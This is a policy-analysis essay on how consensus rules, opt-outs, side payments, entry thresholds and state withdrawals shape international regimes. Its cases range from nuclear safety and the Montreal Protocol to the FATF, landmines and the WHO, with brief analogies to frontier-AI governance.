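In 2023, all but one of the parties that operate nuclear plants covered the principles in their reports, and the remaining party covered them in its presentation, according to the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2023). The next meeting was held from 13 to 24 April 2026, and the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2026) has three sentences on the Declaration. The parties recalled their commitment, noted that national reports confirmed "continued alignment", and reaffirmed their shared aim. The report does not state how many parties with nuclear plants had reported on the principles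 or describe any refit made because of them.

This record shows steady reporting but does not establish that reactors became safer. Many improvements had begun before 2015, and Grossi told the conference that nearly all parties with nuclear plants had already reassessed them after Fukushima or promised to. It is therefore difficult to say how much the Declaration added.

The convention legally requires every party to submit a report, but 13 of the 98 parties submitted none for the 2026 meeting, compared with one of 80 in 2017. None of the 13 has a nuclear power plant, and most had little at stake and few specialists to write a report. In 2023, by contrast, every country operating a plant addressed the voluntary principles. In this forum, a country's interest and capacity seem to have mattered more than whether the text was legally binding.

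War has tested the review process more severely. In 2023 a group of parties complained that the summary report did not accurately reflect important discussions (EEAS's *Joint Like-Minded Statement at the Joint Eighth and Ninth Review Meeting* (2023)). In 2026 Russia submitted a report covering Ukraine's occupied Zaporizhzhia plant as if it were Russian. Britain said that this risked undermining the entire peer review, because only the state that lawfully owns and regulates a plant can report on it (UK government's *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026)). The parties still adopted a summary by consensus. In it they noted that one party had lost control of an installation through armed conflict, and in a footnote they referred readers to the rival statements in a separate report by the president. A similar arrangement might have helped the NPT review a month later.

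The meeting also found a gap in the convention's scope, because it is unclear which new kinds of reactor count as a "nuclear installation". The parties asked the president and vice-presidents to consider letting the next organisational meeting discuss how to address this. The next review meeting is in April 2029.

### A stage on the way to law, or a substitute for it?

Supporters of non-binding norms often describe them as a first stage. States can try out a rule at little risk and learn how burdensome it is, then write it into a treaty with fewer surprises. In nuclear safety, for example, the IAEA published voluntary guidelines on reporting radioactive releases across borders in January 1985. After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, governments drew on these guidelines to write a binding convention on early notification. They adopted it that September, probably months sooner than they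 could have without an existing text.

The opposing argument is that a voluntary text takes away the pressure for a binding one. Governments can tell the public they have acted, and those that opposed a treaty can cite the declaration as proof that a treaty is unnecessary. The 2015 conference openly offered the Vienna Declaration as a way to reach "the same objective as the proposed amendment". The reports of the 2017, 2023 and 2026 meetings show no sign of a new attempt to amend article 18, and the proposals at those meetings mostly concerned the review process itself.

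On this evidence, the Declaration has replaced the amendment. It may still have been the best result available, since an amendment that the United States and Russia refused to ratify would not have applied to their reactors. The sequence was also the reverse of what the stage argument predicts. The European Union put a similar safety objective into binding law in July 2014, seven months before the parties adopted the Declaration, a softer version that countries outside Europe could accept.

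In cyberspace, the stage argument has a powerful supporter in Russia, whose delegation pressed for legally binding agreements at the July 2026 plenary, according to NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026). Most Western governments say that existing international law already applies and that states should first follow the norms they have. Eleven years after the norms appeared, states have not begun negotiating a treaty on their own conduct in cyberspace. They concluded a UN convention on cybercrime in 2024, but it deals mainly with criminals and police cooperation.

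Unlike the Vienna Declaration, which replaced an amendment, the cyber norms have not replaced a treaty, because no treaty text has ever come close to having enough support to be adopted. They also lack the nuclear convention's regular peer review. Such a review would be harder to run for the cyber norms, because a government is unlikely to submit a report on its hacking, whereas it can describe its reactors without embarrassment. Some of the states that endorsed the cyber norms also carry out the operations that the norms discourage, while nuclear regulators all want to prevent accidents.

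## Does consent hold a forum to its least willing member?

In most of the forums described so far, some members wanted stricter rules than they got, as Switzerland did for existing reactors. A common explanation is that a forum that relies on consent can go no further than its least willing member allows. The argument has three steps:

1. Each state accepts only rules that are no stricter than it prefers.
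2. Consensus needs every state.
3. The least willing state therefore sets the rule.

The political scientist Arild Underdal set out the "law of the least ambitious program" in a 1980 book on fisheries in the North-East Atlantic. Hovi and Sprinz (2006), in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, quote his version, which limits collective action to "measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party". Underdal applied the law only where a rule needs the agreement of all significant parties and they judge it only on its own merits. He also assumed that governments weigh the consequences of each option and care only about their own gains.

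Underdal accepted that arguments, payments and pressure sometimes move a reluctant state, but he thought the burden of proof usually fell on those who wanted new rules. In 1998 he added that only a "pivotal" state, one the agreement cannot do without, has a real veto. The conclusion follows from the premises, so the dispute is about how often the premises are true.

### What a state will accept

A state can accept a rule stricter than the one it prefers if the alternative is worse. Hovi and Sprinz show that the order of voting can then decide the result. Suppose two states have a rule with a strictness of 1 and are considering raising it to 2 or 4. One state would like 2 best and the other 4, but both prefer either to staying at 1. If they vote on 4 first, the reluctant state vetoes it, knowing that the keener one will then settle for 2. If they vote on 2 first, the keener state vetoes it,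 and the reluctant one settles for 4. Both votes require unanimity, yet the second order produces the stricter rule. (The example assumes that neither state can credibly threaten to walk out.)

Governments also seldom judge a rule only on its own merits. They can win acceptance for it by linking it to another issue, as the founders of the World Trade Organization (WTO) did with intellectual property. Guzman (2012), in *Against Consent*, says that developing countries accepted the WTO's intellectual property agreement because they could not join the organization without it. Most would have preferred to do without the agreement, and compliance has been a major problem.

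Side payments can do more, because they lower the cost of a rule for a reluctant state. China and India at first refused to ratify the Montreal Protocol because it offered developing countries no money or technology. The London Amendment of 1990 created a fund for this purpose, and both countries joined soon afterwards. Laurens, Hollway and Morin (2023), in *Checking for Updates*, think the fund probably played a part in the two countries' decisions.

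Supporters of a rule can also isolate a reluctant state by compensating its allies. In the 1980s, the European Community needed unanimity to agree on rules for pollution from power stations and other large combustion plants, and Britain was the least willing member. The other members compensated the governments that had sided with Britain, and Britain eventually made concessions. It could still have used its veto, but it would have been the only government to do so, and it needed the others' help on other matters.

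A state that expects compensation for agreeing has a reason to exaggerate its reluctance. Guzman points out that international law strengthens that state's bargaining position, because a state may generally do whatever no rule forbids. An upstream country can pollute a river until its downstream neighbours persuade it to stop, so they may have to pay for clean water.

A state's preferences can also change without any payment, as American policy on blinding lasers did. Many governments would accept a strict rule if their main competitors did, but would refuse it if those competitors stayed out. Such a state has no fixed limit on strictness to use in the argument, because its limit depends on who else joins.

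### How often every state has a veto

Hovi and Sprinz reproduce figures from a database that counts the decision rules for each part of an international environmental regime. Unanimity or consensus accounts for 47% of the formal rules but 79% of the rules governments use in practice. Voting by a qualified majority, such as two-thirds, accounts for 22% of the formal rules but 8% of those used in practice. Governments therefore often give each other a veto that the treaty does not, as they did in 2026 over the Net-Zero Framework.

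The second premise thus describes how forums behave better than it describes what their treaties say. One reason may be that a vote does not settle the dispute. *Abiding by the Vote*, by Schneider and Slantchev, models states that are bound neither by their own vote nor by the result, so they mainly learn from a vote who wants what. Both supporters and opponents can spend resources to get their way. Two kinds of organisation can enforce a decision in this model. Neither is always better, and both work only if members care enough about future dealings. A chair who expects the losing side to keep contesting the result has some reason to avoid a vote.

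### Consensus protects whatever rule already exists

The conclusion also depends on what happens if talks fail. Underdal had in mind states with no common rule, which would each go back to making their own decisions. In a standing forum, the existing rule usually continues. Any member can then block a proposal to weaken it, so under consensus the most willing state, rather than the least willing, decides whether the rule is weakened.

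In 1996 and 1997, Britain led a group of governments that wanted to limit the powers of the European Court of Justice, but they failed because changing the treaty needed unanimity. Similarly, any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council could have vetoed the economic sanctions on Iraq in 1990, but once the sanctions were in force, any one of them could keep them in place by vetoing their removal.

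A minority can block change even when a forum does not require unanimity. CITES, the convention on trade in endangered species, requires two-thirds of the votes to add a species to the list for which trade is banned or to remove one, so a little over a third of the votes can keep a species on the list. The whaling moratorium has survived for the same reason.

This protection has two limits. A state that cannot weaken a rule may be able to leave, and leaving an environmental treaty usually does a state less harm than leaving the European Union. The existing rule can also become outdated. In describing what he called the "joint decision trap", the political scientist Fritz Scharpf argued in 1988 that existing policies fit less well as circumstances change, but a single member that still likes a policy can keep it in place. A strict rule on today's frontier AI systems might survive every attempt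 to repeal it and still do little about the next generation.

### Five states and one rule

A worked example with invented figures shows what a forum gains and loses by giving up consensus. Five states carry on a hazardous activity, and each will accept a rule up to a certain strictness. A state outside the rule stays at a strictness of 1.

| State | Share of the activity | Strictest rule it will accept |
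| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 50% | 2 |
| B | 25% | 4 |
| C | 10% | 7 |
| D | 10% | 8 |
| E | 5% | 9 |

Under consensus the rule is 2, and everyone follows it. The average strictness, weighted by each state's share of the activity, is 2.0.

Now suppose that the forum can adopt a rule by a two-thirds vote and that any state can opt out. With five states, a rule needs four votes, and the strictest rule that four states will support is 4. State A opts out and stays at 1. Half of the activity is now at 1 and half at 4, so the average is 2.5. The forum has done better by letting its largest member opt out.

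If B also leaves after A, three-quarters of the activity is at 1 and a quarter at 4, and the average falls to 1.75, which is worse than consensus. B may well leave, because it might have accepted 4 only assuming that A would be held to the same rule.

| Arrangement | Rule | Who follows it | Average strictness | Lowest strictness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consensus | 2 | All five | 2.0 | 2 |
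| Two-thirds vote, A opts out | 4 | B, C, D, E | 2.5 | 1 |
| Two-thirds vote, A and B opt out | 4 | C, D, E | 1.75 | 1 |
| C, D and E raise their own rule | 7 | C, D, E | 2.5 | 1 |
| The others pay A to accept 4 | 4 | All five | 4.0 | 4 |

With a rule of 4, the opt-out gives a higher average than consensus as long as the states outside hold less than two-thirds of the activity. Their share can grow even if B, C, D and E all stay, because a strict rule can push business towards states that have not accepted it. If companies moving to A raised its share from 50% to 60%, the average would fall from 2.5 to 2.2. At 67%, the opt-out would have no advantage over consensus.

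Paying A to move from 2 to 4 brings the biggest improvement. That move doubles the average, so the other four could afford to compensate A generously if they value the extra safety. They would still have to agree on who pays, and two of them each account for only a tenth of the activity.

A forum could also admit members in sequence. In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), the political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom noted that researchers had paid much more attention to why states want to cooperate than to how a group sets its admission standards and the order and speed in which it admits states. In the example, C, D and E could begin alone with a rule of 7, for an average of 2.5. Lowering the rule to 4 to bring in B would add a member without improving safety, because the average would still be 2.5. If they kept the rule at 7 and made membership valuable enough for B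 to accept it, the average would rise to 4.0. Once B had joined, it could lower the rule only by consensus, like the other members.

This gives founders a reason to start small, but only if membership brings benefits that outsiders lack. It also leaves half or more of the activity outside the rule until the process ends.

### When one careless state can cause the whole harm

An average is the right measure when harm adds up across states. A tonne of ozone-destroying gas does the same damage wherever it is released, so strict states can partly make up for lax ones. Other harms depend on the worst performer. If five states share a coast and each builds its own stretch of dike, the sea comes in at the lowest stretch, and raising the other four does not keep it out.

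Economists call protection of this kind a weakest-link public good, a term Jack Hirshleifer introduced in 1983. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, study a milder version, the "weaker-link" good, in which the smallest contribution matters most but the others still count. They also study the reverse, "better-shot" goods, in which the largest contribution matters most. Their cross-border examples of such goods include dike building, atmospheric monitoring and the control of computer viruses.

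For a pure weakest-link harm, consensus scores 2 and the opt-out scores 1 (last column of the table), so letting A opt out makes everyone less safe. For a harm between the two extremes, the choice depends on how much the lowest strictness matters relative to the average. If the lowest counts for a third of the result and the average for two-thirds, consensus and the opt-out both score 2.0. If the lowest counts for more than a third, consensus is better.

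A rule reached by consensus may still be too weak. If the sea rises to a height of 3, a dike of height 2 floods just as a dike of height 1 would, and the members have spent money on a rule that protects nobody. A forum facing a weakest-link harm therefore has the strongest reason to pay or pressure its least willing member before settling for what that member will accept freely.

Conditional willingness is also more of a problem here. If A leaves its dike at 1, B gains nothing by building to 4, so B can stop even if it doesn't fear losing business to A. When the harm depends on average effort, by contrast, B's effort still reduces the damage if A does nothing.

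Some harms from frontier AI, such as fraud carried out with AI tools, add up across countries, so rules covering most of the market would help. But a single developer that loses control of a dangerous system, or lets someone steal it, could cause a disaster however careful its competitors were. The same forum could therefore reasonably let states opt out of rules on fraud but insist that every major state take part in rules on security.

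### High compliance with easy rules

The average in the example is accurate only if states obey the rules they accept. Writers on international law have often been optimistic that they do. Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, for example, thought states mostly keep their treaties without any threat of punishment, and that breaches usually come from vague wording, weak administration or changing circumstances. On that view, a forum needs good reporting and technical help more than sanctions.

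Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is high but doubt that it proves much. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed her district's orchestras. She counts the mistakes at fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district without cuts, and finds few in either. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but her orchestras may have switched to easier music.

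Treaties pose the same problem, because governments choose which ones to write and rarely spend years negotiating a text they expect to break. States can comply perfectly with a treaty that changes very little, so Downs and colleagues look at a treaty's depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

They use a model of tariffs to show why depth matters. Two states each charge a tariff of 100% unless they cooperate, and a treaty would cut both tariffs by the same percentage. In any one period, a state does better by cheating while the other complies. If it cheats, the other state abandons the treaty for a set number of periods, and the cheat loses the benefits of cooperation. As the cuts get deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from the treaty, so it takes a longer punishment to deter cheating. A cut of 5% needs a punishment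 of two periods, and even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than 37.19%.

That figure depends on the model's assumptions, including an interest rate of 5%, and is not an estimate of any real limit. The direction of the result is more general. In the five-state example, B has more to gain from secretly breaking a rule of 4 than from secretly breaking a rule of 2. A forum that gives up consensus to adopt stricter rules will probably also need better inspection and harsher penalties, and states that would not accept the rules may not accept the inspection or penalties either.

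The argument also affects how to interpret the record of consensus forums. Governments have reported diligently on the Vienna Declaration, but it left regulators wide discretion over existing reactors. Their reporting is therefore weak evidence of how they would have treated the binding text that Switzerland proposed.

### Guzman's case against consent

Guzman argues that international lawyers value consent too highly. If any affected state can refuse a change, only changes that benefit every state can pass. Such a veto blocks harmful reforms, but it also blocks reforms that would help most states and hurt a few. Negotiators who reach agreement often do so by weakening the text or making it ambiguous.

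Guzman takes seriously the two main reasons for requiring consent. One is that states may ignore rules they never accepted. He replies that a high rate of compliance is a poor goal. States would comply perfectly with a law telling people to inhale oxygen and exhale carbon dioxide, without changing what anyone does. States break the ban on war crimes in almost every major war, yet the ban is worth having if it prevents some of those crimes.

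The other reason is legitimacy. A procedure that gives affected states a chance to understand a rule and object to it may filter out bad rules. Guzman grants this but notes that the argument is partly circular, since rules made without consent seem illegitimate partly because states are so attached to consent. An old rule can also lose its legitimacy when most states want to change it and a minority refuses.

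As a remedy, he proposes that international organisations and courts issue more non-binding rules without every state's agreement, and that governments expect each other to follow them. In the five-state example, this would resemble a rule of 4 that A has not accepted but would be criticised for ignoring.

Guzman's argument is strongest for harms like war crimes, where partial compliance is worth having because each crime prevented is a gain, whatever happens elsewhere. Partial compliance may be worth almost nothing against a weakest-link harm. His remedy also relies on criticism to persuade the states that refused, but the General Assembly's 2018 vote for a new list of cyber norms did not win over the minority.

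### What 371 environmental treaties show

Laurens and colleagues studied which treaties states update, using 371 environmental agreements from 1945 to 2015, each between at least three states. By the end of that period, states had formally changed 141 of them (38%) at least once, by amendment or by adding a protocol.

The researchers expected states to revise a treaty when they learned something new about each other's preferences or behaviour, or about the environment. Their statistical model estimates how soon a treaty changes after signature or after its previous change, and gives a hazard ratio for each treaty feature. A ratio of 2 means that, at any given time, a treaty with the feature is twice as likely to change as a similar treaty without it.

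| Feature of the treaty | Hazard ratio |
| --- | --- |
| No original signatory has ratified, compared with all of them | 26 to 42 |
| More states have joined later (one unit on a logarithmic scale) | 1.4 to 1.5 |
| The text provides for amendments or additions | About 2 |
| Signatories differ more in their UN voting (one unit) | About 1.9 |
| The treaty sets up a regular meeting of states | No clear effect in the full sample |
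| The treaty provides for dialogue with scientists, companies or campaigners | No clear effect |

The first ratio looks so large because it compares two extremes. On the lower estimate, a treaty that 80% of its signatories have ratified is about 1.4 times as likely to change as one that 90% have ratified. Laurens and colleagues interpret a failure to ratify as a credible sign of dissatisfaction that leads the other states to revise the treaty. Their main example is the fund that brought China and India into the Montreal Protocol.

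The result for regular meetings matters most for standing forums. The effect was not significant in the full sample, but it became significant once Laurens and colleagues removed extreme outliers. When they analysed protocols and amendments separately, treaties with regular meetings were 3.4 times as likely to gain a protocol and 4.6 times as likely to be amended. They code MARPOL, the treaty with the most changes, as having no meeting of its own. But states amend MARPOL through an IMO committee that meets regularly, so in substance it belongs with the treaties that have a forum.

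Differences among the signatories do not seem to prevent change, which counts against a simple version of the least-willing-member argument. Laurens and colleagues suggest that states that disagree may begin with a vague treaty and add to it in stages. The number of signatories had no clear effect on change either, although each extra member of a consensus forum is another state that can refuse.

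These figures don't measure whether the rules became stricter, since a revision that weakens a treaty to please a reluctant state counts the same as one that tightens it. They also leave out less formal changes. For example, the convention on sea turtles in the Americas counts as unchanged since 1996, though its parties have added many resolutions. Treaties in other fields may change less often, because environmental science moves quickly.

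Selection limits the findings in two further ways. First, the governments that set up a regular meeting may be the ones that already expected to revise the treaty, so the meeting's apparent effect may be due to their intentions. Laurens and colleagues control for the subject, the depth of the treaty and the differences among its signatories, but they cannot rule this out. Second, the sample contains only treaties that states concluded, and no statistical method can correct for this within the sample. It omits treaties that were never written because one government refused, as well as amendments that failed, so the data cannot show how much the least willing states prevented.

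A better test would keep the issue the same and change the voting rule. The European Community came close to this in the late 1980s, when its members negotiated over catalytic converters, which clean car exhaust. The talks stalled over small cars while decisions had to be unanimous. After the Community moved to majority voting, its members agreed on an ambitious standard. Hovi and Sprinz note that other factors also helped. The outvoted governments also had no right to opt out, so the case is better evidence about binding majorities than about the looser votes that most international forums allow.

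## When a major state stays out or leaves

The European governments that lost the vote on catalytic converters still had to apply the new standard. Few international forums can force a large state to accept a rule it opposes. Such a state can refuse to join, join but opt out of later changes, leave, or stay in and block changes. Each choice affects the other states differently.

### Four positions

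Russia never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, but five nearby states did, and for more than a decade they gave up a weapon that Russia kept. All five left after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania completed their withdrawal in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed in early 2026. Abramson's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. States can remain in a treaty for years even if a neighbour stays out, then leave once that neighbour threatens them. The treaty has held up better further from Russia. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) counts 162 parties, including Lebanon, which joined recently.

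China joined the Montreal Protocol in 1991 but did not ratify any later amendment for more than ten years. Zhao and Ortolano, in *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, trace this mainly to methyl bromide, a pesticide that farmers found hard to replace. China's environment agency wanted to ratify, but the agriculture ministry and the state tobacco monopoly objected. The other parties kept tightening the controls. China had already accepted the limits on CFCs, the core of the agreement, and those limits stayed in place while it held off on the later amendments.

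The United States left the WHO in January 2026. A member that leaves can take money and staff with it and encourage others to leave. Argentina has also given notice of withdrawal.

India blocked a nuclear test ban treaty as a member of the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum that had negotiated it. In August 1996 it refused to join a consensus on the text, partly because the treaty set no timetable for nuclear disarmament. Blocking can deny a rule even to states that want it, as the American campaign against the Net-Zero Framework has done so far, but those states can then take the text to another forum. In 1996 Australia took the test ban treaty to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3, but under its terms the treaty cannot enter into force unless India ratifies it.

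### Trade limits and a fund

The Montreal Protocol penalizes states that stay out by restricting their trade with parties. Article 4 bars parties from importing the main CFCs from non-parties starting in 1990 and from exporting to them starting in 1993 (NUS Centre for International Law, *1987 Montreal Protocol*, 2019). It also provides for limits on products that contain the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A non-party can be exempted if the parties find that it fully complies with the controls and reports its data.

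Zhao and Ortolano describe how the Chinese government was divided over whether to join the Montreal Protocol. The chemical ministry worried about its new CFC plants, and the State Planning Commission thought China lacked the money and technology to replace the chemicals. The Ministry of Light Industry wanted to ratify because it oversaw the makers of household refrigerators, which would lose export markets if China stayed out. The ministries eventually agreed that China would not sign until the Protocol guaranteed financial and technical help.

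China had a strong bargaining position because it was the largest producer and consumer of these chemicals in the developing world, and its output could grow quickly. It proposed an international fund in 1989 and joined India in lobbying for one. Both argued that rich countries had caused most of the damage and should pay for most of the repair. In 1990 the parties created the Multilateral Fund on an interim basis, with $160 million for three years and up to $80 million more as other countries joined. China ratified in June 1991 and India in 1992.

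This is good evidence that the fund influenced China, because the ministries had set their condition beforehand and ratified soon after the parties met it. The effect of the trade limits is harder to isolate. They gave one ministry a reason to join but did not persuade the government as a whole, and the import ban had barely begun when the parties agreed on the fund. China also wanted to look like a responsible power and to keep up with new technology.

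The fund continued to matter after ratification, because a country could not draw on it without submitting a national plan and yearly data. China missed its own voluntary targets for 1996, changed its methods, and met the mandatory freeze on CFCs in 1999. For methyl bromide, a similar condition worked against the fund's purpose. China needed money to test alternatives before deciding whether to ratify the next amendment, but it could receive only a little until it ratified.

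Donors had less reason to pay once the reluctant states had joined. By December 1994 the fund was almost $10 million short of what it needed for projects it had found eligible, and some experts told Zhao and Ortolano that rich countries had slowed their payments after developing countries ratified. Chinese officials pushed for an early phase-out partly because they feared the money would stop.

### Inspecting every ship to the same standard

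A forum can also regulate an absent state's companies without that state's consent. Article 5 of MARPOL, the convention on pollution from ships, requires parties to give the ships of non-parties "no more favourable treatment" than those of parties. SOLAS, the convention on ship safety, has a similar rule. A ship registered in a non-party has no certificate under the relevant convention, so port inspectors must check the ship itself. They can detain it until the owner repairs serious faults.

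Suppose a country with a large fleet refuses a rule on fire pumps. Its shipowners can save money by leaving out the pump, but they then have to give up trade with every port that enforces the rule. Few will do that, so most of the country's ships carry the pump even though its government never agreed to the rule. European maritime authorities have coordinated their inspections under the Paris Memorandum since 1982. They share their results, so a shipowner cannot escape scrutiny by switching from Rotterdam to Marseille.

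Inspection works best for equipment that inspectors can see in port. It is much weaker against misconduct at sea, and it misses ships that avoid strict ports, including many of the old tankers that carry sanctioned Russian and Iranian oil.

A state with busy ports can also use them to impose a stricter rule than the forum has agreed to. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska in 1989, the US Congress required new tankers calling at US ports to have double hulls. The IMO adopted a comparable rule in 1992.

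### Entry thresholds

A state that accepts a costly rule early may lose business to states that wait. A treaty can protect early adopters by taking effect only once the states that have ratified it account for enough of the activity. The Montreal Protocol needed eleven ratifications from states that together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the listed chemicals, and it met this threshold in time to take effect on 1 January 1989. The IMO's ballast water convention needed 30 states with 35% of world shipping tonnage. Ships take on ballast water for stability, and it can carry invasive species. States adopted the convention in 2004, but it did not take effect until 2017.

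The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited developed countries' greenhouse gas emissions, shows how a ratification threshold can give one state a veto when another stays out. To enter into force, the protocol needed 55 ratifications, including from developed countries that together accounted for at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States had about 36% of those emissions and Russia about 17%. Without the United States, the other developed countries could still reach 64%, but without Russia as well they could reach only 47%.

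After President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol in 2001, it could not take effect without Russia. Russia ratified it in November 2004, six months after the European Union agreed to terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization. President Vladimir Putin had publicly linked the two. But Russia's emissions had collapsed along with Soviet industry, so the protocol required no cuts and gave Russia spare permits that it could sell. The trade deal may have brought forward a decision that Russia had good reasons to take anyway.

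The nuclear test ban has a stricter threshold because it names the states that must ratify. The treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, lists 44 states that had nuclear reactors when they negotiated it, and all of them must ratify before it takes effect. Several governments considered India's participation essential and insisted on listing it, but India refused to sign. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. The treaty still needs ratification by nine states: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States.

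Other states can make up for an absent one when a treaty's threshold is based on shares, unless the absent states' combined share is too large, but not when the treaty lists the states that must ratify. The drafters had a reason for the list, since a test ban without India or Pakistan would have left out two of the states most likely to test, and both tested in 1998. But the ban cannot enter into force until every listed state ratifies, so 35 ratifications from the list are not enough.

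The treaty's preparatory organisation nonetheless runs a worldwide network of stations that detect explosions, which the treaty brought about. From 1999 to 2025, North Korea was the only state that openly tested a nuclear weapon. This is hard to credit to the treaty alone, because the United States had stopped testing in 1992, four years before the treaty existed. The United States also had more data from past tests than any other country, so a general halt preserved its lead.

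### Listing governments that fall short

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. Reviewers from other countries examine each government's laws and how well they work. If the FATF finds serious weaknesses and the government agrees to a plan to fix them, the country goes on a "grey list". The worst cases go on a "blacklist", and the FATF can ask all countries to take countermeasures against them.

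Most of the pressure comes from banks. According to National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026), a listing does not itself impose duties on American banks, which follow American law, but they consider it when assessing risk. Transactions with a grey-listed country can take longer and cost more.

Côte d'Ivoire carried out financial reforms after the FATF put it on the grey list in October 2024. The government strengthened bank supervision, made it easier to find out who owns companies, and brought more prosecutions. The FATF sent a team to check the reforms and removed the country from the list on 30 October 2026 (allAfrica, *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms*, 2026). The reforms followed a plan that the FATF had agreed with the government, so the listing probably influenced at least their timing.

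The FATF's grey list and blacklist contain few powerful states. Business Standard's *FATF adds Kuwait, Papua New Guinea to increased monitoring list* (2026) names 22 jurisdictions on the grey list in February. After changes in June and October, 18 remained, including Angola, Nepal and the British Virgin Islands. Vietnam was the most populous, and none belonged to the G20 group of large economies. The blacklist contained Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. Turkey and South Africa, both G20 members, were previously on the grey list and left it after reforms.

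Russia is the best evidence that listing can change a large state's behavior. It was on the FATF's first list of uncooperative jurisdictions in June 2000. It passed a law against money laundering in 2001, came off the list in 2002 and joined the FATF in 2003. At the time, Russia wanted foreign investment and closer ties with Western governments, and Putin had his own reasons to monitor the money of rich businessmen. After the invasion of Ukraine, the FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but did not list it, despite Ukraine's repeated requests. Listing requires consensus, and Russia still trades with several members.

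The FATF has criticized the United States but has not listed it. In 2016 FATF reviewers gave the country their lowest rating for its rules on identifying the real owners of companies. Congress passed a law in 2021 that required companies to report their owners, and the FATF raised the rating in 2024. In March 2025 the Treasury, under a new administration, exempted American companies from reporting. Peer review may have helped those in Washington who already wanted the law, but it did not prevent the exemption.

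### Compliance without membership

A state outside a treaty may still follow most of its rules. The United States has never joined the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which covers navigation, fishing zones and deep seabed mining. President Ronald Reagan objected to the part on mining, but in 1983 he announced that the United States would follow the convention's rules on traditional uses of the sea, such as navigation. He also claimed the 200-mile economic zone that the convention allows. The American navy has since sailed through waters where it thinks coastal states claim more than those rules permit.

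In 1994 other governments agreed to rewrite the mining rules, largely to meet American objections. President Bill Clinton's administration signed the new agreement, but the Senate has never voted on the convention. Germany and Britain, which had also held back over mining, did join. The concession therefore brought in several industrial states but not the United States, which had done the most to obtain it. Payments from the Multilateral Fund, by contrast, went mainly to countries that had already ratified.

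In April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining, including in areas beyond any country's jurisdiction, where the convention has an international authority issue licenses. The order relies on a 1980 American law that Congress intended as a stopgap until a treaty took effect. The United States has kept to the navigation rules, which suit a country with a large navy, and rejected the mining rules it disliked. This pattern suggests that it follows the navigation rules more because they match its interests than because the convention influences it.

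Landmines are a harder case, because the US armed forces gave up a weapon they said they needed. Abramson reports that the United States had used anti-personnel mines only once in recent decades, in Afghanistan in 2002, had stopped making them, and was the world's largest funder of mine clearance. According to Just Security, the United States promised in 2014 not to produce or acquire any more and to look for a way to join the Mine Ban Treaty eventually.

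Trump reversed the policy in 2020, and President Joe Biden restored most of it in 2022, with an exception for the Korean peninsula. But in November 2024 Biden approved sending anti-personnel mines to Ukraine (Mutalov, 2024, *U.S. to Supply Landmines to Ukraine*). After returning to office, Trump rescinded Biden's policy. The Department of War, as the Pentagon is now called, replaced it with interim rules in a memo issued on 2 December 2025 (Department of War, 2025). The rules set no geographical limits and let regional commanders approve the use of mines in major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances.

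The memo still limits the armed forces to mines that self-destruct within 30 days and have a back-up that disables them. It also requires them to obey the CCW's protocol on mines, which the United States has joined. The protocol is much weaker than the Mine Ban Treaty, but the memo cites its terms as law. The restraint that came closer to the Mine Ban Treaty was only a presidential policy, so the next president could rescind it.

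It is too early to tell how much the new policy has changed in practice. Human Rights Watch's *US use of air-dropped landmine systems in Iran* (2026) cites images suggesting that American forces scattered anti-vehicle mines in or near populated parts of Iran in March 2026. The Mine Ban Treaty covers only anti-personnel mines, so these images alone do not show that the United States has used a weapon the treaty bans.

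The treaty may still have influenced the United States by making mines more embarrassing to use and harder to deploy alongside allies that had banned them. This would help explain why administrations of both parties held back for so long. But American forces also rarely had to defend a long front in those years. Their restraint has weakened as planners have returned to preparing for wars between large armies, which suggests that much of it depended on circumstances.

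### The American withdrawal from the WHO

Trump gave notice in January 2025 that the United States would leave the WHO, and his administration declared the withdrawal complete on 22 January 2026. CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) attributes the decision to the organisation's handling of COVID-19, its failure to reform and the influence of some member states. Rubio and Kennedy (2026), in *Termination of U.S. Membership in the World Health Organization*, say the country was "freeing itself from its constraints".

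The WHO's constitution has no article on leaving. When the United States joined in 1948, it reserved the right to leave, on condition that it gave a year's notice and paid its dues for that year in full. It has not paid its dues for 2024 and 2025, and estimates of the debt range from about $260 million to $278 million. According to CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt*, the WHO considers the withdrawal incomplete until the United States pays. This gives the WHO a legal argument but little leverage. The World Health Assembly suspended the American vote for 2027, the usual penalty for a member with two years of arrears, but this took little from the United States, which did not attend the Assembly in May 2026.

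The United States had provided nearly a fifth of the WHO's budget overall, and about a third of its funding for health emergencies, half for tuberculosis and three-quarters for HIV and other sexually transmitted diseases. Swissinfo's *How funding cuts shook up the World Health Organization* puts the immediate funding gap at about $600 million by the end of 2025. The WHO cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about 20%. By late January 2026 it had cut 1,241 posts, according to Free Malaysia Today's *WHO chief says turmoil creates chance for reset* (2026).

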